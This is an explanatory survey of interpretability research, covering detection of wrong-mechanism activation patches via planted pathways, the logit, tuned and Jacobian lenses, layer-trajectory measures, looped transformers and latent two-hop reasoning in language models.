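Liu and Chen ran each intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. They labeled it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on.

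Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations at the patched site could identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Some distance measures looked more useful when unsuccessful interventions were included, but researchers base their claims on the successful ones.

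Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the patch. It works as follows.

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Run the patched input and note the answer and its logit difference, L.
3. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer, and record the new logit difference, L′.
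4. Divide the loss by M, the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts:

HPC = max(0, sign(L) × (L − L′)) / M.

As an invented example, if L is 5, L′ is −1 and M is 4, HPC is 6/4 = 1.5, which means that unusual neuron activity accounts for more than a typical natural margin. Changes that have no effect on later layers score 0.

The table gives the range of average AUROCs over both tasks and all four models. The last row shows a variant that first moves each layer's activations towards combinations found in similar natural runs.

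| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because these pathways push individual neurons outside their normal ranges, which is what HPC is designed to detect. For the silent family, restricting the neurons nearly switches the pathways off, and the label is defined by switching them off. In-range pathways are the harder test, and HPC scored no higher than 0.70 on them in the three larger models. The variant raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored at chance (0.48). HPC covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and self-repair can distort its estimate of the loss.

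DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with any of the first three families present, the pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. The model's own mechanism was still available, but the pathway was easier to exploit. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share of successes that relied mostly on the pathways was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

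They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations varied most. On the gender task, DAS still succeeded 8 to 26 per cent of the time, mostly through planted pathways. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model in which it was tried. On the gender task, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not help the restricted version of DAS, whose remaining successes still relied almost entirely on the pathways.

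### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show that an intervention can go wrong in this way, but not how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the original models, adding the name task in three of them. With whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1 was at most 0.8 per cent in every model and task, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

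Restricted DAS gave a stricter test because it has to find another way to change the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 24 to 33 per cent of the time when barred from only the original DAS direction and the single most variable direction. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, and neither did any of the 210 successes on the name task in GPT-2 when Liu and Chen excluded four directions. The models probably spread the real signal over more directions than the researchers had excluded, which fits the view of Wu and colleagues that DAS often finds genuine distributed structure.

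Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the most variable direction was excluded, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on the "is" or "are" task had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. All of these cases came from patches at the last token, where whole-activation patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. They involved neurons that are active on natural inputs but that the patch pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and compensation by later layers could have inflated the scores.

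On the planted models, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three families, but at most 2.6 per cent from the in-range family. The low rates elsewhere are therefore good evidence that standard patches on these simple tasks rarely depend on individual neurons taking abnormal values. They provide little evidence about whether the patches depend on unusual combinations of normal values.

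### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

A patch can also mislead without opening a hidden pathway, because a component's effect may depend on what the rest of the model is computing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this dependence. They compared restoring a component in the corrupted run with disrupting it in the clean run:

interaction = (clean − disrupted) − (restored − corrupted).

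Suppose that the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Restoring one head raises the corrupted score to 0.5, an effect of 1.5. Disrupting the same head lowers the clean score to 2.5, an effect of only 0.5. The interaction is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the head matters less when the rest of the model is processing the clean input. (These numbers are invented.)

The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it simply add up. Otherwise, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

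|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and C is the maximum curvature of the later computation. Larger changes therefore leave more room for interaction. When the researchers gradually moved six GPT-2 heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

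The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters. When prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings from restoring and disrupting GPT-2 small's heads were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompt in the name task used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vig and colleagues made only small changes to the prompts in their gender-bias experiments, which may explain why the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

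In the name task, one name mover had the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored (2.58) but ranked twelfth when disrupted (0.29). Restoring a single head that detects repeated names did almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt contained no repetition to detect, but disrupting it in the clean run did clear damage. Either ranking alone would therefore leave out important heads. The size and sign of the interaction help show what kind of role each head plays.

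Interactions between groups of heads can reverse the effect of an ablation. Ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

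## Following the hidden state from layer to layer

In state-trajectory analysis, researchers run the model once, save the residual stream after every layer, and study how it changes. This does not alter the model's computation, so it cannot switch on a hidden pathway as a patch can. In the spider question, researchers could look for a layer at which the stream first indicates "spider" and a later one at which it first indicates "8". They would need a way to translate a mid-layer vector into words, called a lens.

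### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest translation is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix, W_U, to an activation h_ℓ from layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A tutorial, *J-Space* (2026), shows this for Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Among the layers shown, the lower ones gave generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

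The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word along the same direction as the last layer. This is roughly true of late layers but less so of early ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens's readouts favour some tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for these differences. They train a separate linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. But a map trained this way can learn to show results that the model has not yet computed, because they help to predict the output. For example, if "spider" in a middle layer usually leads to "8", the map can learn to show "8" at that layer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form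 a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a prompt requires unstated steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says. For a single prompt, the Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t gives the effect of a small change at layer ℓ and position t on the final residual stream at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The lens uses the average of these matrices over 1,000 prompts and all such pairs of positions:

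J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then proceed as with the logit lens:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. On the same Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 the readout shifted to "legs" and "claws".

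Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. Suppose that a small push towards "France" always raises the score of "France" by 1 and the score of the current question's answer by 3. That answer is "Paris" in a prompt about capitals and "euro" in one about currencies. Over ten prompts with ten different answers, the average effect is still 1 for "France" but only 0.3 for each answer.

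The averaging also discards most of the map. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined an averaged Jacobian spanning 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. Its top word matched the model's final prediction only 2 per cent of the time, but it still preserved "Italy" in a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", which never names the country. They attribute this to different prompts' Jacobians mostly cancelling, which leaves the few directions on which they agree.

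Including later positions matters because a model may retrieve information well before it has to output it. After reading "Michael Jordan", for example, it may already represent "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, Nanda (2026) notes that single-position versions of the lens scored only slightly better than the logit lens. The useful range may still be short. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) break the readout down into a few concepts that the model may express soon.

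Nanda also explains why a Jacobian should skip ahead less than a fitted map. Suppose a later component adds 1 to the score of "legs" whenever the amount of "spider" in the stream exceeds 0.5. If that amount is always 0 or 1, a fitted line has a slope of 1, so it predicts "legs" wherever "spider" is present. The derivative is 0 at both values because a tiny change does not cross the threshold, so the Jacobian leaves out the later step.

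### Turning the lens into an intervention

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it a J-lens vector. They can exchange two concepts by swapping how much of each vector an activation contains. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for the original concept and its replacement. The swap is

c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c),

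where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the activation's two coordinates, and σ exchanges them. For example, let the vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and let h be (3.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are 3 and 1, since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the first two entries of h. Exchanging them gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third entry, which lies outside both directions, stays the same. Simple dot products would have given 3.6 and 2.8 instead of 3 and 1, because the two vectors overlap.

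Unlike ordinary activation patching, the swap does not need a second prompt. It also makes a narrower change, so it could test "spider" as an intermediate step. On two-hop facts in general, it produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of prompt. Replacing "France" with "China", for instance, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

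Swaps worked best for concepts that were strongly present in the original activations. They worked well for countries but badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers without the representations that the lens reads, or the lens vectors may be poor matches for its representations of numbers. A failed swap is consistent with both explanations.

Successful swaps need controls too. *JLence*, a reproduction run on a single Mac with open models, also replaced "France" with "China" and got the expected changes. But in Gemma-2-9B, the same edit also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 0.72, so the edit had replaced something more like "European country" than "France". In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" in the German control was only about 0.005.

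### Measuring the path itself

Unlike a lens, which describes what an activation contains, the measures in the table describe how the state moves. Here h_ℓ is the state entering layer ℓ, u_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ is the update the layer adds, and δ is the difference between two runs that start almost identically.

| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Token rank | Place of a chosen token in the lens's list at each layer | 1 is the top word |
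| Relative step size | ‖u_ℓ‖ / ‖h_ℓ‖ | How much the layer changes the state |
| Alignment with the state | cos(u_ℓ, h_ℓ) | Positive values strengthen what is there, negative values erase it |
| Change of direction | cos(u_ℓ, u_ℓ₊₁) | 1 is straight on, 0 is a right-angled turn |
| Sensitivity | ln(‖δ_n‖ / ‖δ_0‖) / n | Positive if a small difference grows over n steps, negative if it shrinks |

Suppose a two-number state moves from (4, 0) to (3, 1) and then to (3, 3). The first update is (−1, 1). Its size relative to the existing state is 0.35 and its alignment with that state is −0.71, so it partly erases the state. The second update is (0, 2), and the cosine between the two updates is 0.71, a turn of 45 degrees. If a difference of 0.01 between two runs grows to 0.04 over these two steps, the sensitivity is ln(4)/2, or about 0.69 per step. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*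 applied similar measures to two methods for reasoning in hidden vectors. It found stable behaviour in CODI and expanding behaviour in Coconut.

Gurnee and colleagues used a related measure to study how a model resolves an ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two country names' embeddings, with a proportion α of one and 1 − α of the other. They then calculated how far the resulting activation lay along the line between the two unblended cases:

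share = (h_α − h_0) · (h_1 − h_0) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖².

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. A small change in the blend could therefore have a very large effect near the threshold and almost none elsewhere. The jump first appears at about the depth where J-lens readouts become coherent, although this measurement doesn't use the J-lens.

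### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in sequential steps, problems with more steps should require more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Their main analyses used Llama-3.1-70B on ten school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

The layers' behaviour changed abruptly around the middle of the model. Relative step size dropped there and recovered only in the last few layers. Alignment changed sign at the same point, from mostly erasing the existing state to strengthening it. (A layer that erases one feature and adds another can hide the new one from this measure.) To find out whether later layers build on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured the change in each later layer's update:

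‖u_ℓ − ū_ℓ‖ / ‖u_ℓ‖,

where ū_ℓ is the update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, although it affected the current prediction just as much. It had almost no effect on later tokens. The logit lens began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mainly refines the next-word probabilities.

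They then calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation, and found that it did not increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or the number of steps in multi-hop questions. They also replaced the activation at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer. For arithmetic, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, including those needed only for the last step. A model working through the steps in order should have needed the later tokens in deeper layers. Linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model also worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

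This is good evidence that these models did not generally use more depth for harder problems. It does not rule out short chains of steps, because a depth score averages over many layers and a two-step chain may fit within the same range as a one-step answer. The J-lens has since shown intermediate sums at successively later layers in Claude Opus 4.5, but the model was different and the measurement was much more specific.

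### Models that repeat their layers

Some models can add depth by running the same layers again. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, passes its input through two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat any number of times, and then two closing layers. With 16 repetitions, the input passes through 68 layers. The model could use the extra repetitions to work through a problem without writing out intermediate steps.

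Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps in sums like 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn works through this sum in order, the rank of the intermediate result, 6, should improve before the rank of the answer, 7. They selected 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single-digit numbers. Both ranks improved quickly in the first few repetitions, with the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples, the order reversed around the sixth repetition. Lu and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a re-evaluation but did not investigate it.

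More repetitions also did little to improve accuracy. When Huginn answered GSM8K problems directly, it got 3.1 per cent right with four repetitions and 4.9 per cent with 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9 per cent under strict marking.

The readouts depended on the lens. After the fourth layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse". A "coda lens", which applies the model's final two layers before the unembedding, gave digits from the same state. After the block's first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues compared ranks only at the layers where each lens worked best, and they said a subtler form of step-by-step reasoning could have gone undetected by both lenses.

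Wang and Reid returned to Huginn with the J-lens in September 2026. For a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third repetition and remained so through all 16. Interventions indicated that Huginn, which receives its encoded input again at every repetition, was recomputing the answer each time rather than holding it in memory. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from the eighth repetition on, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to chance. When they replaced the input with that of a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the change at the twelfth repetition.

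They also found a false trend caused by the lens. Each J-lens they fitted to Huginn worked only in about the last two repetitions before the layer it mapped to. When they fitted lenses for only some repetitions, concepts seemed to accumulate as the model ran. With a lens for every repetition, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through the middle of the run. A trajectory can therefore reflect the distance between the layer being read and the layer the lens maps to, so comparisons between layers should keep that distance constant.

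In Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times, harder examples did take more passes. For a question about the Eiffel Tower's country, "Paris" was the top word after the first pass. For a riddle about the boot-shaped country, the first pass showed words such as "footwear", and "Italy" appeared in the second. The answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth. Three examples are too few to establish a general rule, but they show the kind of sequence that Lu and colleagues looked for in Huginn.

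### Readable information that the task does not use

In the earlier example, Claude kept writing Spanish after researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". That example comes from a larger test of whether a model uses what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with eight passages, swapping the J-lens vectors that correspond to language names. The table shows more of the tasks for the Spanish passage.

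| Task | Original answer | After replacing "Spanish" with "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with one French sentence changes language | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed answers to questions about the language or facts connected with it on nearly every trial. It had little effect on the continuations or on detecting a change of language. The readouts were similar in every task, so a researcher who had only those would have had no reason to expect this difference.

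A test with line lengths showed that a model can also use information that the lens does not reveal. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue 11 passages with line breaks at a regular width. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, yet the lens showed almost no numbers, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, Claude never wrote a number, but the lens showed numbers at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

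*JLence* did not reproduce the language result in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its swap changed the named language from Spanish to French, but it also made the models continue the passage in French. *JLence* suggests that the separation between the two kinds of task may appear only in larger models. Differences in method could also explain the result.

A readout can identify the right computation even when its vector has no effect. Bhatia, Blank and Nanda (2026), in *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, asked Qwen3.6-27B for the lowest common multiple of two numbers, which can be found by multiplying them and dividing by their greatest common divisor (GCD). For 27 and 90, whose GCD is 9, this gives 27 × 90 / 9 = 270. The token "gcd" appeared in the middle layers for every question they tried, which suggested that the model uses this method, but the token's J-lens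 vector was not causal.

They therefore built a new vector for each GCD value by averaging activations over 20 prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. Replacing the vector for 9 with the one for 3 could change the answer to 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. This supports the suggested algorithm, although the model may also use others. If they had tested only the lens vector, they might have wrongly dismissed the clue.

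The same study found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for puns and other ambiguous text. Removing the activation's component along these tokens' lens vectors generally changed nothing, but pushing the activation in the opposite direction made the model miss puns. Bhatia and colleagues think the lens vectors only approximate the model's real directions, so removing them leaves part of the signal behind. A stronger push can compensate, but it also adds any error in the vector. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, likewise describes the J-lens as more useful for reading than for intervening.

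### Limits of the lens and results on open models

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete view of what the model represents. Each vector stands for a single token, but many concepts need several tokens. Bhatia and colleagues suspect they found more descriptions of computation in Qwen because its vocabulary has Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. Even in the middle layers, the small set of J-lens vectors active at a time explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

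Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. The early layers may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain such concepts but the averaged Jacobian fails to translate them. The experiment with blended country names suggests that something in the model changes where the noise ends. But at least some of the noise comes from the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that a modified lens gives far fewer incoherent tokens at early layers and sometimes reveals concepts that the J-lens never shows.

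The method needs few enough prompts that others can check it. According to Nanda, an average over ten prompts works almost as well as one over 1,000. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia used 25 prompts to reproduce several findings on Qwen3.6-27B, including those on text in other languages. They could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in their setup or to the weaker model.

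On small models, the J-lens may have no advantage. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on that model. *JLence* compared how often each lens's top word matched the model's next token. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens, but at layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens matched 10.7 per cent of the time, against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. Matching the next token is an odd test of the J-lens, which also covers words the model may say later. On a question whose answer was "Paris", the J-lens ranked that word first by layer 25 of Gemma-2-9B, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens showed mostly noise until layer 31.

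## Two-hop questions answered in one pass

The question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" joins two facts through "spider", a bridge entity that the question never names. Two-hop questions like this are a common test of hidden multi-step computation because researchers know in advance what the unwritten step should be. Models often answer separate questions about the two facts correctly but get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap and found that it did not narrow as models got larger.

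Whether a model combines the two facts or has learned the answer directly also matters for editing. If the model stores the answer to the two-hop question separately, changing one of the underlying facts, as ROME does, will leave that answer unchanged.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately in three Llama 2 models. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother's name, Lula. Their dataset has 45,595 such prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations, and pairs each one with a one-hop version ("The mother of Stevie Wonder is").

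For the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"), so that the phrase no longer referred to him. If the model works out who the singer is, the original phrase should score higher than the changed one. Chance would give this result half the time. When they changed the song, the original phrase scored higher at the best layer for 71 per cent of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model. When they changed the relation, the figures were 63 and 76 per cent.

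For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model answer the two-hop prompt more as it answers the one-hop prompt. They measured the agreement as

C = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂),

where p₂ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts and H is cross-entropy. This works even if the model is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother, since it should then make the same mistake on both prompts. They nudged the activation x in the direction that most increases the recall score R:

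x̂ = x + α∇R(x).

For a very small α, C changes at the rate ∇C(x) · ∇R(x), so the test is whether this product is positive. If the gradients were (0.5, −0.1) and (1, 2), for example, the product would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and increasing recall would bring the two answers closer together. At the best layer, the product was positive for 64, 65 and 61 per cent of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest. In an untrained model, it was positive about half the time. Unlike the first hop, the second therefore did not improve with model size.

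In the smallest model, at most 46 per cent of prompts passed both tests, against 25 per cent by chance. Results varied widely between combinations of relations. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 combinations passed both tests more than 64 per cent of the time when the researchers changed the song or its equivalent. Prompts about the national anthem of the country led by a named president had strong results in all three models.

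These percentages count only the direction of an effect, so a nudge that raises agreement slightly counts as a success even if it could never change the answer. Reporting the best layer also makes the results look somewhat stronger. But Yang and colleagues examined only one token and one layer at a time, so they may have missed reasoning spread across several tokens or layers.

### When the second hop comes too late

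In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which each hop takes place. Their example was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could still answer with one part removed, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that each model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

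To read activations, they used Patchscopes, a method Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It copies an activation into a separate prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". The copied activation replaces the one at "x", and the model should then name and describe the entity that the activation encodes. For example, an activation from "Imagine" might yield "John Lennon".

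Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") in 46 to 75 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the model, and the final answer at the last token of the prompt in 71 to 86 per cent. The table shows the average layer at which each first appeared. The last two columns come from an experiment on the questions the models got wrong.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at subject | Answer at last token | Errors fixable at subject | Errors fixable at last token |
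|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared in earlier layers than the answer. Between those two points, mostly in the middle layers, information moved from the subject to the last token. When Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject over seven neighbouring layers, the model often no longer gave the right answer.

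This order may explain why a model can store both facts and still answer incorrectly. Suppose a 32-layer model stores facts about marriages in layers 8 to 15 but does not identify "John Lennon" until layer 20 (these layer numbers are invented). By then, the layers that could supply "Yoko Ono" have already run. Back-patching tests this explanation. In this example, researchers would save the activation from layer 20, run the same prompt again, and insert the saved activation at the same token at layer 6. The layers that store facts about marriages would then process "John Lennon".

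Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the errors. However, a question counted as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some corrections may be due to chance. The method also can't yet improve a model in practice, because nobody knows in advance which combination to use.

The evidence that the first hop itself happens late is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. Patchscopes can also make a step look earlier than it was, because the copied activation still passes through the remaining layers of the second prompt. Those layers may finish computing "John Lennon" from an activation that contained only part of the information.

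### Shortcuts and invented facts

Removing part of a question does not catch every shortcut. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might correctly answer the United States simply because it associates her with that country, without working out that the year was 1984. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, note that a test designed to eliminate shortcuts found only limited evidence of hidden reasoning in large models.

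A stricter control is to teach the model invented facts that appear nowhere else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not with another invented fact. The success is strong evidence that models can compose facts internally, because the answers to these mixed questions appear nowhere in the training data. The failures show that learning two facts separately does not guarantee that a model can combine them.

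### Learning to look up one entity after another

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch, which gave them control over every fact and question in its training data. They invented 500 people in five groups of 100 and linked each person to people in the next group through 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained the model on all the individual facts plus a sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions that used combinations absent from the training data.

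The number of possible questions is 100 × 20ᵏ, where k is the number of hops. The table shows the smallest training sample tested that gave more than 80 per cent accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

With half as many three-hop questions, accuracy was only 4.9 per cent. The model needed more training questions mainly because relations could be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned to answer four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and four-hop ones, reduced the number of questions needed for four hops from two million to 100,000. Mixing in the easier questions from the start did not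 reduce that number.

One experiment used a patch that changes one person in the chain to test how the model solved four-hop questions. Suppose the chain runs from Jennifer to Robert, Ann, Tom and Mary. Another question has a different person in Robert's place but the same three people after him. The experiment copies that question's last-token activation into the original run at one layer. If the model has not yet used Robert to find Ann by that layer, the wrong person should lead it to a wrong answer. If it has already found Ann, the answer should stay correct, because Ann belongs to both chains.

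Changing the first person had its strongest effect in the first layer and little effect higher up. Changing the second person mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people mattered in still deeper layers. These results are much more direct evidence of a sequence than decoding names layer by layer, because they show when the model stops depending on each person. The whole sequence took place at the last token, whereas in the pretrained models Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity usually appeared first at the subject.

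Yao and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of layers L must grow with the number of hops k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the activations and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention patterns do not depend on the person in the question. The relations come before that person's name, so the final tokens have to receive everything about them through attention. With too few layers, attention cannot carry enough bits to distinguish all the possible combinations of relations. But for GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. It cannot explain why the trained model used several layers for four.

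### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu studied models that learn only the separate facts and never see a two-hop question. For example, a GPT-2-style network might learn that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder and that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. They suspected that the network learns two unrelated versions of Stevie Wonder, one as an answer and one as a subject.

The patching test ran the network on the first fact without its answer ("Superstition", singer), saved the activation at "singer", and inserted it in place of "Stevie Wonder" in the second fact (Stevie Wonder, mother). If the saved activation were equivalent to the one it replaced, the network would answer "Lula", but the test failed completely.

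The proposed remedy, the identity bridge, adds training examples in which the input and the target output are the same, such as "Stevie Wonder". Networks trained this way could answer two-hop questions without having been trained on any. Accuracy was nearly perfect when each subject had a single first-hop relation, but it fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine.

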